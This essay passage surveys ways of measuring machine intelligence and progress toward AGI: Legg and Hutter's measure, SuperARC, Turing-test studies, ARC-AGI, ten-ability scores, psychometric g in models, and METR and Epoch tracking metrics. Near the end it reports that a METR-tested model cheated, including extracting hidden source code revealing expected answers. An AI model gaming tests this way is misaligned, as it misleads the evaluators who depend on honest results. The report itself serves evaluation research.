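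Legg and Hutter acknowledged from the beginning that changing the reference machine can change how agents compare. Legg and Veness (2011) write in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that the choice can cause serious problems in the worst case, citing a 2009 paper by Hibbard on bias in formal measures of intelligence.

Defenders have three main replies. One is to allow only simple reference machines, which would exclude the left-pressing machine. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, though it could matter for agents less complex than the machine. They did not prove this, and somebody would still have to decide how to measure a machine's simplicity.

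Another reply is to let agents practise on samples from the machine before the test. Legg and Veness say that very powerful agents such as AIXI will then score highly whichever machine the testers choose. This helps with the left-pressing machine, because a capable agent would soon learn to press "left" and score at least as well as the agent that can do nothing else. But the test would then barely distinguish between the two agents.

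A third possibility is to choose a reference machine that resembles the real world, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. Legg and Veness think this would make the measure more relevant to real problems but be far harder to develop. Genewein and colleagues concede that the choice of machine may be a practical problem as well as a theoretical one, and suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources. But people would decide which sources are interesting, so a measure meant to avoid human judgement would again depend on it.

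### Versions that a computer can run

Legg and Veness turned the definition into a working test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They chose BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, as the reference machine. The test generates environments by picking symbols at random until a program ends. Each additional bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so short programs turn up more often without anyone having to calculate their complexity. An agent's score is its average result over the sampled programs.

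This differs slightly from the original definition, because every program that produces an environment, not only the shortest, adds to that environment's weight. Legg and Veness deal with the halting problem by discarding any program that needs more than 1,000 steps in one turn. About 90% of programs stay within the limit. They add an instruction that produces random symbols, so that environments can be unpredictable, and remove code that does nothing, such as adding one and then subtracting one. They also run each program twice, the second time with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random has an expected score of zero.

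The choice of BF affects what the test measures. Legg and Veness explain that a language built around lists would favour agents that are good with lists, and one built around logical rules those that are good at logic. A very simple language such as BF favours small mathematical and logical puzzles, much like those in some IQ tests. A high AIQ would be good evidence that an agent learns abstract puzzles quickly, but much weaker evidence that it could run a company or write a novel.

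Random sampling and the zero baseline appeared in earlier work by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, who proposed an "anytime" intelligence test in 2010, using the computing term for a procedure that can give an answer whenever somebody stops it. They wanted a universal test that could assess artificial, robotic, terrestrial or extraterrestrial life without a bias towards humans. Hernández-Orallo had already designed the C-Test, published in 2000, in which the test-taker continues a series of letters. The test estimates the complexity of each series with a measure that includes running time, and he and others have given its questions to people. Legg and Hutter objected that the test-taker only answers questions and never has to act, and that each series has one explanation much simpler than all the others, which is rarely true outside a test.

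*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2018) shows how hard it is to interpret a score shared by different species and machines. Researchers have shown dolphins, sea lions, pigeons, elephants and many other animals two groups of objects and rewarded them for choosing the smaller or the larger one. It is fairly easy to write a program that does this perfectly using basic image recognition and counting. The program would outscore the dolphin, but few people would conclude that it was more intelligent. Hernández-Orallo warns that the obvious remedy, averaging over many tasks, may give a meaningless score if results on different tasks aren't comparable. He proposes measuring a task's difficulty by the amount of computation needed to find an acceptable way of doing it, so that testers can at least compare results at similar levels of difficulty.

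### SuperARC

*SuperARC* (Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Communications* in June, presents the most ambitious recent test of this kind. The team, led by Zenil, offers it as a test for both AGI and superintelligence. The name recalls ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that Zenil thinks requires a system to behave like a human.

SuperARC measures two abilities, compression and prediction, which the paper treats as equivalent. A short program that generates a sequence captures its rule, so running the program further predicts what comes next. A good predictor can also be used to compress a sequence. If it gives a probability of p to the symbol that actually comes next, a good code can store that symbol in about log₂(1/p) bits. A predictor that gives a probability of 90% to the right digit every time could therefore compress 100 binary digits into about 15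 bits. Zenil compares this to science, which replaces long tables of planetary positions with a few laws.

The paper doesn't claim that this covers all of intelligence. A system could excel at SuperARC and completely lack common sense or social intelligence.

Since nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, the team estimates it with two methods that Zenil and colleagues developed over more than a decade. The Coding Theorem Method (CTM) runs a vast number of small programs and counts how often each short string comes out. Strings that come out often are simple. A string that makes up 1/1,024 of all the output gets a complexity of about 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The Block Decomposition Method (BDM) extends this to longer strings by cutting them into blocks, looking up the CTM value of each different block and adding the base-2 logarithm of the number of times it appears. If a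 block with a CTM value of 20 bits appears eight times, it adds 20 + 3 = 23 bits to the total instead of 160.

The paper describes limits to these estimates. The results depend on block size, and BDM can miss a pattern that crosses from one block to the next. Over long distances, BDM detects only statistical regularities such as repetition, much as ordinary file compression does.

In the first experiments, three models that specialise in forecasting series of numbers had to predict the last digit of binary sequences, some random and some with a simple hidden structure. On the structured ones, Lag-Llama was right 70% of the time, while TimeGPT-1 and Chronos barely reached the 50% expected from guessing. In other experiments, chatbots wrote formulas or programs to reproduce sequences of whole numbers, and made more mistakes as the sequences became more complex. When ChatGPT wrote code in seven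 programming languages, most of its correct programs simply printed the sequence.

The main ranking comes from a test called SuperARC-seq, in which each model had to give a formula for each of 100 short binary sequences. The team sorted the answers into four kinds. A correct answer could be a genuine formula, an "ordinal" answer that just lists the positions of the 1s, or a copy of the sequence. All other answers were wrong. The score is

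φ = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100,

where ρ₁, ρ₂ and ρ₃ are the shares of genuine formulas, ordinal answers and copies. Each δ is a number between 0 and 1 that is meant to show how well answers of that kind compress the sequences. A model that only copies can't score more than 0.01.

The table shows some of the 28 language models in the ranking, together with the team's own reference method.

| System | Genuine formula | Ordinal | Copy | Wrong | Score |
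|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI/BDM/CTM (reference) | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| o1-mini | 0% | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.034 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0% | 81% | 0% | 19% | 0.033 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.007 |
| Grok-3 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 98% | 0.001 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

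Only Claude 3.5 and Llama 4 Scout found any genuine formulas. Fifteen models, including almost all the newer ones, got every sequence wrong. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since replaced even the newest.

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models have been getting worse at basic algorithmic reasoning while improving on tests designed around people. Zenil suggests that companies optimise their models for the human tests. Differences in how the models approached the task seem at least as likely an explanation. ChatGPT-5.2 can surely copy a short string of zeros and ones, which would have earned it more than its score of zero. It may have tried to find a real formula, as the task required, and failed, while some older models just copied the string. The team also used the simplest possible prompt, to avoid giving hints, so the models had little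 indication that a correct copy would score higher than a failed attempt at a rule.

The zeros are also hard to reconcile with what AI systems did in mathematics in the same year. The interview with Zenil in Nautilus opens with an amateur who used ChatGPT to solve a 60-year-old problem posed by Paul Erdős. Zenil replies that such systems are no longer pure language models, because their makers have connected them to symbolic tools that reason by explicit rules. He had long said such tools were necessary. But he also says the deep-learning school, which holds that pattern matching and more data are enough, now seems more right than he had believed.

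The team also prepared 90 sequences of whole numbers for the test, and the models did much better on them. The team left these out of the main ranking because the models had probably memorised many well-known sequences and their formulas. This is a reasonable worry, but a critic could answer that the ranking omits the material on which the models did best. The team checked that the scores stay stable when they resample the 100 binary sequences. This suggests that which binary sequences they use matters little, but it does not show that using only binary sequences was harmless.

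### Whether the gold standard is fair

SuperARC uses CTM and BDM to sort its sequences by complexity and to help decide which ones count as structured. It then uses BDM to judge how well each answer compresses its sequence. The two methods also top the ranking with a perfect score of 1.000, in a row they share with AIXI, which nobody can run. According to the paper, CTM/BDM "would achieve perfect scores in all categories" and excels "by design". This makes the 1.000 closer to a definition of success than to a measured result, though the scores of the systems tested might still be accurate.

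Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues defend their use of BDM on three grounds. First, the models fail mostly on short sequences, where the estimate is most accurate. Second, the failures occur over a broad range of complexity, so small errors in the estimate would not change the conclusion. Third, their reference method finds actual programs by systematic search, without relying on BDM's estimates. The first two points address BDM's accuracy, but the objection is that BDM isn't independent. The third is better, since a program that reproduces a sequence does so however it was found. However, CTM works by listing the output of tiny programs in advance, so it should have the greatest advantage on short sequences.

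The compression term δ has a different problem. Compression means making something shorter, but δ compares the complexity of the sequence with that of the formula only after adjusting each for its own size. In theory, the shortest program for a sequence has almost no pattern left in it, because otherwise a still shorter program could produce the same sequence. Its complexity is therefore about as high as it can be for its size, which would give an excellent answer a low δ. The published figures show something similar. Three models that copied every sequence received a δ of 0.762, the value for an answer exactly as complex for its size as the sequence, while Claude 3.5's genuine formulas received only 0.449. So δ is higher for copying than for finding a rule, and the intended order of the answers comes entirely from the divisions by 10 and 100, which the team chose.

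The objections apply to the claim that the gap between 0.042 and 1.000 shows how far language models are from superintelligence. They don't affect the simplest finding, that fifteen models failed 100 times out of 100 to give a formula that reproduces its sequence. Anyone can check this without using CTM or BDM.

A fairer test would be quite easy to organise. An outside group could write many kinds of programs, publish part of each program's output and keep the rest secret. Language models, CTM/BDM and people would then try to predict the hidden part and be scored on the share of digits they got right. Supporters and critics of language models could both accept these rules beforehand, because the scoring would not depend on any competitor's method.

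The published ranking includes no people, so some would need to take part. Earlier research by Zenil and others found that people are best at producing random-looking sequences at about age 25, but that is a different task. The SuperARC paper says only that humans could solve its problems in principle and would not necessarily do well. A person who just copied out all 100 sequences would score between 0.007 and 0.008, ahead of 17 of the 28 language models.

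## Tests that compare machines with people

The main reason to test machines against people is that people are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts. McPherson (2021), in *The case for psychometric artificial general intelligence*, points out that a person can often repeat a new task after seeing it once or twice, and sometimes do it without having seen it at all. If most people pass a test easily and a machine fails it, the machine probably lacks something that general intelligence involves. Comparison with people also makes scores easier to interpret, since 60% on an unfamiliar test means little to a reader who doesn't know how people score.

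### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" He argued that if the answer depended on how people normally use the words, it should be found by an opinion poll, which he called absurd. He replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often as before.

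Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this prediction is separate from the test itself. Many people mistakenly think a machine passes the test if it fools 30% of interrogators for five minutes.

Turing admitted that the game might be unfair to machines, because something could fail by thinking very differently from a person. He called this objection very strong, but answered that it wouldn't matter for a machine that did play the game well, so a pass would count for more than a failure.

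The game also can't show that a machine is superhuman. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The reply, 105,621, comes after about thirty seconds and is 100 too low. A machine that answered instantly and correctly would reveal that it wasn't human, so a superhuman machine could win only by hiding what it can do.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the three-party game with modern language models in 2025. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, each interrogator questioned two witnesses on a split screen for five minutes, knowing that one was a person and the other an AI. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a shy young person who used internet slang, and interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, reached 56%, which was not clearly different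 from guessing. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 reached 36%. ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that mostly turns a user's statements into questions, got 23%, slightly more than the 21% for the far more capable GPT-4o.

This is a harder test than the two-party version, in which the interrogator talks to one witness and says whether it is human. A machine can do well in the two-party version just because people are trusting, but in the three-party version the interrogator cannot judge both witnesses to be human. In an earlier two-party study by Jones and Bergen, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time. *Who are you?* also cites a two-party game with more than 1.5 million players, who chatted for two minutes and identified their partner correctly in 68% of all games but only 60% of games against a bot.

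Interrogators judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time, so it passed in the sense that they did worse than they would have by guessing. If it had been indistinguishable from the human witnesses, they would have chosen it about 50% of the time. An interrogator who reversed every judgment would have been right 73% of the time, so GPT-4.5 must have differed from the people in ways that interrogators noticed and misread.

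The result also doesn't show how much the game has to do with intelligence. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without improving its reasoning, and ELIZA did about as well as GPT-4o. In five minutes, an interrogator has little time to find out whether a witness can learn something new. Jones and Bergen also ran a replication with 15-minute conversations, but an interrogator who knew the typical weaknesses of language models might still do much better than the average one. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model has passed the three-party test in Finland, but asks which signs of humanness the judges relied on and whether the same model would pass in other social settings.

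McPherson objects to pass-or-fail tests in general. The proposals he reviewed include making a coffee, founding a successful business and inventing a better scientific theory. Success at one such task can't show that a system would adapt to a different one, and if two systems both fail, the result doesn't show which came closer to passing. He prefers a set of many tasks that neither the system nor its makers have seen in advance, as in the tests psychologists give to people.

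### Learning efficiency and ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a test of this kind in 2019. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) summarises his argument that skill at a task is different from intelligence, because enough training data can produce skill without any general ability to reason. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it needed. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game, one after 50 games and the other after 50 million. The first is far more intelligent by this definition, unless its designers built in knowledge of card games.

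In Chollet's formula, success at a task counts roughly in proportion to

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience),

where generalisation difficulty is how far the final test goes beyond anything the system has practised. He defined these quantities in terms of program length, so nobody can calculate them exactly, for the same reason that nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's score.

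His benchmark, now called ARC-AGI, avoids the calculation by trying to give every test-taker the same starting point. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with an input and an output in each pair. For example, an input might contain several green outlines, and the output might show the same outlines with the completely closed ones filled in yellow. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input, getting every cell of the output right. The tasks assume only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as ideas about objects, counting and simple geometry, which people have from birth or acquire very early. They require no language or school knowledge.

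The human baseline, meaning the performance of a described group of people on the same tasks, was rather informal at first. Researchers at New York University later gave the public tasks to people they recruited online. The average participant solved about 64% of the harder set, but nearly every task was solved by at least one person. In 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation tested candidate tasks for ARC-AGI-2 on more than 400 members of the public and kept those that at least two people had solved within two attempts. It could then report a human score of 100%, although the average participant got only about 60%. A model that scored 80% would beat the average participant but fall well short of the human score, because the 100% describes what the group solved collectively.

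The foundation made the test harder as models improved. After years of little progress by language models, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first version in December 2024, and 87.5% with much more computing power. ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but combined several rules in one task or made a rule depend on context. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) gives GPT-5 Pro a score of about 18%. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls and the goal. The score depends on how many actions this takes compared with people. This is closer to Chollet's definition because it directly measures how efficiently the player learns. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the software around the model.

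A sceptic could object that the test's designers keep moving the boundary. The revisions are legitimate by Popper's standard, since each new version came with tasks that a later machine could pass, and machines have passed many of them. But the revisions are evidence against treating any single version as a test of AGI. o3 did well on the first version, then failed on a new set of grid puzzles that ordinary people can solve, which should not have happened if its first result had shown general intelligence.

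Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *On the Measure of a Model* that tests of intelligence predict practical usefulness badly. They compared ARC-AGI scores with rankings from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and found that a model with a higher ARC-AGI score did not necessarily rank higher there. This finding is compatible with Chollet's view, because he set out to measure how efficiently a system learns, and people may prefer a chatbot for what it already knows or for its manner.

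### A profile of ten abilities

ARC-AGI tests a narrow range of reasoning. The ten-component score of Hendrycks and colleagues covers far more because it follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which the makers of most major intelligence tests rely on. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored as follows on each component, out of 10 points.

| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
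| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each component has smaller parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, includes deduction, induction, planning, understanding what other people know, and a card-sorting task in which the test-taker works out an unstated rule after being told "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 got no points for the card-sorting task. Both models scored zero out of four on avoiding made-up facts. Few people would find the memory storage questions, such as "What topic did we discuss yesterday with her?", hard.

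The breakdown makes some old disputes more concrete. The 2023 paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" claimed that GPT-4 could solve novel problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the same model 0 out of 10 for solving novel problems on the spot. The two groups used different tasks, so a reader can compare them and judge which better test the ability to solve novel problems.

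Hendrycks and colleagues try to keep the score from depending on particular datasets. They describe the tasks a system must be able to do, and usually treat a good result on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient. They also recommend rewording questions or using similar new ones, because AI companies sometimes train on material close to the tests.

Hendrycks and colleagues base their human baseline on a description of a person and do not report scores from a sample of people. Their definition says that an AGI matches a well-educated adult, but they explain that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, and that a college degree is not enough. Many well-educated adults would presumably score less. A machine that exactly matched one of them would then meet the written definition but score below 100%. Giving the whole test to a few hundred adults would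 show how far below 100% well-educated people score.

The examples are also in English and depend partly on culture. The theory describes how abilities vary among people, who all have human brains, and a machine's strengths and weaknesses may not divide along the same lines. It still makes sense to test for both long-term memory and reading, because both are part of an ordinary adult's abilities.

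### One number from ten

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system scoring 90% overall but 0% for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. If that system scores 100% on the other nine abilities, its arithmetic mean (the sum of the scores divided by ten) is 90%. Its geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) is 0%, because one score is zero.

Which rule is better depends on how many abilities most tasks need. If most need only one or two, a system without long-term memory can still do most tasks, and 90% is a fair summary. If most need all ten, it can do almost nothing. A human comparison is Henry Molaison, who could no longer form lasting memories of new events after brain surgery in 1953. He still scored above average on an intelligence test, but he needed care for the rest of his life. People who think of general intelligence as the ability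 to reason will probably say that he had it. Those who think of it as the ability to manage a job and a household have more reason to prefer a strict rule.

Fourati thinks the arithmetic mean is too lenient, and proposes a score that averages over many rules. For ten abilities with scores s₁ to s₁₀, the generalised mean is

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p).

M(p) is the arithmetic mean at p = 1 and the harmonic mean at p = −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. The lower p is, the more the weakest abilities count. Fourati's coherence score is the average of M(p) over p from −1 to 1. A system with the same score in every ability gets that score whatever p is, so only uneven profiles score below their arithmetic mean.

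This method lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total above.) The table also includes results for the imaginary system, calculated with the same formula.

| Rule | Nine abilities at 100%, one at 0% | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 90% | 57% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |
| Geometric mean with Fourati's minimum | 25% | 16% |
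| Coherence score | 38% | 24% |

The third row exists because Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny minimum value, so that a single zero doesn't make the whole result zero. His published figures fit a minimum of 0.0001%. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends on that choice, and would be 39% with a minimum of 1%.

The coherence score is also very sensitive to small changes in ability scores near zero. If a grader gave GPT-5's memory storage 1% instead of 0%, the model's coherence score would rise from 24% to about 36%, while its arithmetic mean would rise by a tenth of a point. Fourati considers an imaginary successor that is identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% for memory storage. Its arithmetic mean would be 61% and its coherence score about 56%. This one modest improvement would close most of the gap between the lenient rule and the strict one. The coherence score also ranks a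 system with 40% in everything above the one with nine perfect abilities, which many people would find odd.

Fourati supports his score by comparing it with other tests. GPT-5 scored 18% or 10% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version of the model, which is closer to his 24% than to 58%. GPT-4's 7% is close to its 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of hard reasoning problems. This is weak evidence because it covers only two models, each compared with a different benchmark, and a benchmark's percentages depend on how hard its designers made the questions. If the ARC Prize Foundation had included more easy tasks in ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5 might have scored 58% there too.

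The newest model with published ten-component scores is GPT-5, from 2025. Anyone grading a newer model by hand should look especially closely at memory storage, because a small disagreement about that component could double the coherence score while barely changing the total.

### Whether machines have a general factor

Using a single score means assuming that the abilities belong together in some way. For people, there is good evidence that they do. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a general factor, which he called g, underlies performance on all of them. Researchers now often look for g with principal component analysis, in which the first component is the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation between test-takers. In people, it typically accounts for 40–60%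 of the variation.

Krakauer applied the same method to AI, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. He collected published results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Only 19 had scores on all five of his main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation between these models, much more than it does in people.

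Time explains part of this. Among children aged five to fifteen, shoe size and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age. Similarly, later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time from each benchmark, the first component fell to 77%. He also cites a study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who found a general factor of about 66% among 591 models. So a general factor seems to exist statistically, and it is at least as strong as the human one.

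The decline in Krakauer's title is a fall in the share of variation accounted for by the first component, from 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 77% among seven released in the following six months. He attributes this to companies specialising in areas such as programming or long chains of reasoning, after a period when they all trained larger versions of much the same design on more data. His explanation is plausible, but seven models in each group are too few to be confident of the decline. Krakauer also notes that a benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they all approach full marks, which could weaken the correlations even if no company had specialised.

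He also finds hints of a second factor, which would separate models that reason at length from those that mainly recall what they have learned. His statistical check did not confirm it, and the hints came partly from a group of only four models.

He also found that, after removing the general factor, most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He takes this to mean that gaining strength in one area makes models weaker in another, but the negative average is not informative, because the calculation itself produces it. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so removing it leaves remainders that add up to nearly zero for every model. If a model is above its own average on some benchmarks, it has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks and equal variation, this alone makes the average correlation −1/4, almost exactly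 what he found. Individual correlations may still be informative, such as the positive one that remained between competition mathematics and graduate-level science.

Even a very strong general factor would not show that any model is generally intelligent in the sense of AGI. The factor describes how test-takers differ and does not depend on how good they are. If every model answered between 1% and 5% of the questions on every test, and the same models always came out on top, the first component would account for nearly all the variation even though every model did badly. Krakauer says that AI models exhibit general intelligence "in strictly psychometric terms", which is true only in this limited sense. Ilić and Gignac preferred the term artificial general *achievement*, because their results looked more like accumulated knowledge than the ability to solve new problems.

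The cause of the factor is also uncertain. It could be a shared ability, but it could also be that the models learned from overlapping text and that companies tune them to the same well-known benchmarks. Psychologists have disagreed about a similar question in people for over a century. Some think that g is a real capacity of the brain, and others think that tests correlate because each draws on many small abilities, some of which other tests also use.

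Dhar and colleagues think AI evaluators can ignore this dispute and measure how well a system performs over a wide range of tasks, without assuming that a hidden quantity called intelligence explains the results. They add that an average is not enough, since one system might fail only at trivial tasks and another only at the hardest. They therefore arrange tasks by difficulty and call a system more general if its successes are less spread out along that scale.

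Under this definition, a more capable system can count as less general. Suppose one system solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, and another solves every task up to difficulty 4. The second system's successes are more spread out, so by the formula it is only one eighth as general as the first. The number might describe how predictable a system is, but it would have to be published alongside a measure of how much the system can do.

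### Levels compared with skilled adults

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale in 2023 that keeps breadth and level of ability apart. It rates a system's performance by comparing it with people:

- Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person.
- Competent: at least as good as the median skilled adult.
- Expert: at least as good as the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
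- Virtuoso: at least as good as the 99th percentile.
- Superhuman: better than everyone.

The scale has one column for narrow systems and another for general ones. The chess program Stockfish is superhuman but narrow, while Morris and colleagues placed the ChatGPT of 2023 at the lowest general level, "emerging AGI". A superhuman general system would be artificial superintelligence (ASI). Two people who disagree about whether ChatGPT is AGI could therefore agree on its place in the table and differ only about what level a system must reach to count as AGI.

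"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so a translation program is compared with people who can translate. This is a much higher standard than comparison with the general public, most of whom would score zero at translating Finnish. But the proposal didn't include a set of tests, so to place a general system on the scale, somebody has to choose the tasks, find skilled people for each one and decide how many exceptions to allow. Like other tests based on human abilities, the scale also can't rank systems that surpass everyone.

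Testers also have to decide which tools each side may use. Krakauer compares testing a modern model without its tools to testing a literate person who isn't allowed to write anything down. If the model may search the web and run programs, its human competitors should presumably have a computer as well. If the people may also use an AI system, the test compares the model with people assisted by AI, and a model that was superhuman against unaided people might no longer count as superhuman.

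In 2026 Google DeepMind published a framework that replaces the single level with a profile. It divides cognition into faculties, including some that the ten-component scale doesn't list separately, such as attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing what one knows). Testers would give the same tasks to AI systems and a representative sample of adults, then report where each system falls in the range of human scores for each faculty. This would supply the measured baseline that the ten-component score lacks, and nobody would need to choose between an arithmetic and a geometric mean. Readers would still have to decide whether to call a system AGI if, for example, it scored above 99% of adults in reasoning and below 90% of them in learning.

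## Measures that track progress without defining AGI

Some researchers choose a quantity they can measure for every model and track how fast it grows, so they don't have to decide whether a system is AGI. For many purposes, this is more useful than deciding. For example, a company that has promised stronger safeguards for more capable models needs to know what its next model will be able to do and how soon, and it can't learn either from whether the model is called AGI.

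A single benchmark is of little use for tracking progress because models usually reach the top of it within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*. Two widely used measures avoid this problem. The evaluation group METR orders tasks by how long they take people, and the research organisation Epoch AI links many benchmarks into one scale.

### METR's time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR chose task length because AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps, often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with any single step (METR, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, 2025).

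*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between one second and 30 hours. One three-second task is to say which of four files is a shell script, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and a task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. If one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no human times.

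Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and software marked every attempt as a success or a failure. Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the results, which in rearranged form is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task of length t, and h and β are chosen to make the curve fit best. When t equals h, p is 1/2, so h is the 50% time horizon. Success falls more steeply with task length when β is larger.

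Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of attempts at 30-minute tasks and 20% of attempts at eight-hour tasks. The curve through these points has β = 1 and h = 2 hours, because 1/(1 + 1/4) is 80% and 1/(1 + 4) is 20%. The model's 50% horizon is therefore two hours, although it attempted no two-hour tasks, and its 80% horizon is 30 minutes.

Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. When GPT-5's estimated horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

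### How the tasks ran out

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and its o3 (2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 207 days (95% confidence interval: 166 to 240 days). They trusted this trend more than any single model's horizon because unusually easy tasks would lengthen every model's horizon together.

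The trend still depends on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and moved to new testing software. These changes raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Counting only models since 2024, the doubling time was 89 days.

The larger set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. The shortage of long tasks became a problem as models improved, because fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes. If the model in the example had also completed most of the eight-hour tasks, and there were few longer ones, a horizon of 20 hours might fit its results about as well as one of 100. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to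 66, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The following month, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its horizon depended on how METR scored attempts that involved cheating.

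| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

Leaving out the attempts in which the model cheated removed all the data for several long tasks, which helps explain an upper limit of more than five years of full-time work. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. METR considered none of the three figures robust, but judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

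In November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks, including much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies partly on a report in The Information, says that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

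### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks, although most models have scores on only a few of them. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which extends the index to include people, had scores for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark. A plain average would unfairly rank a model tested only on hard benchmarks below one tested only on easy benchmarks.

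Psychologists have a method for this problem, called item response theory, which can compare people who answered different questions. It places people and questions on the same scale. In its simpler versions, as a textbook by Petersen explains, a question's difficulty is the level of ability at which half of people get it right. The ECI treats models as the people and whole benchmarks as the questions. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the formula, which in standard notation is

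expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

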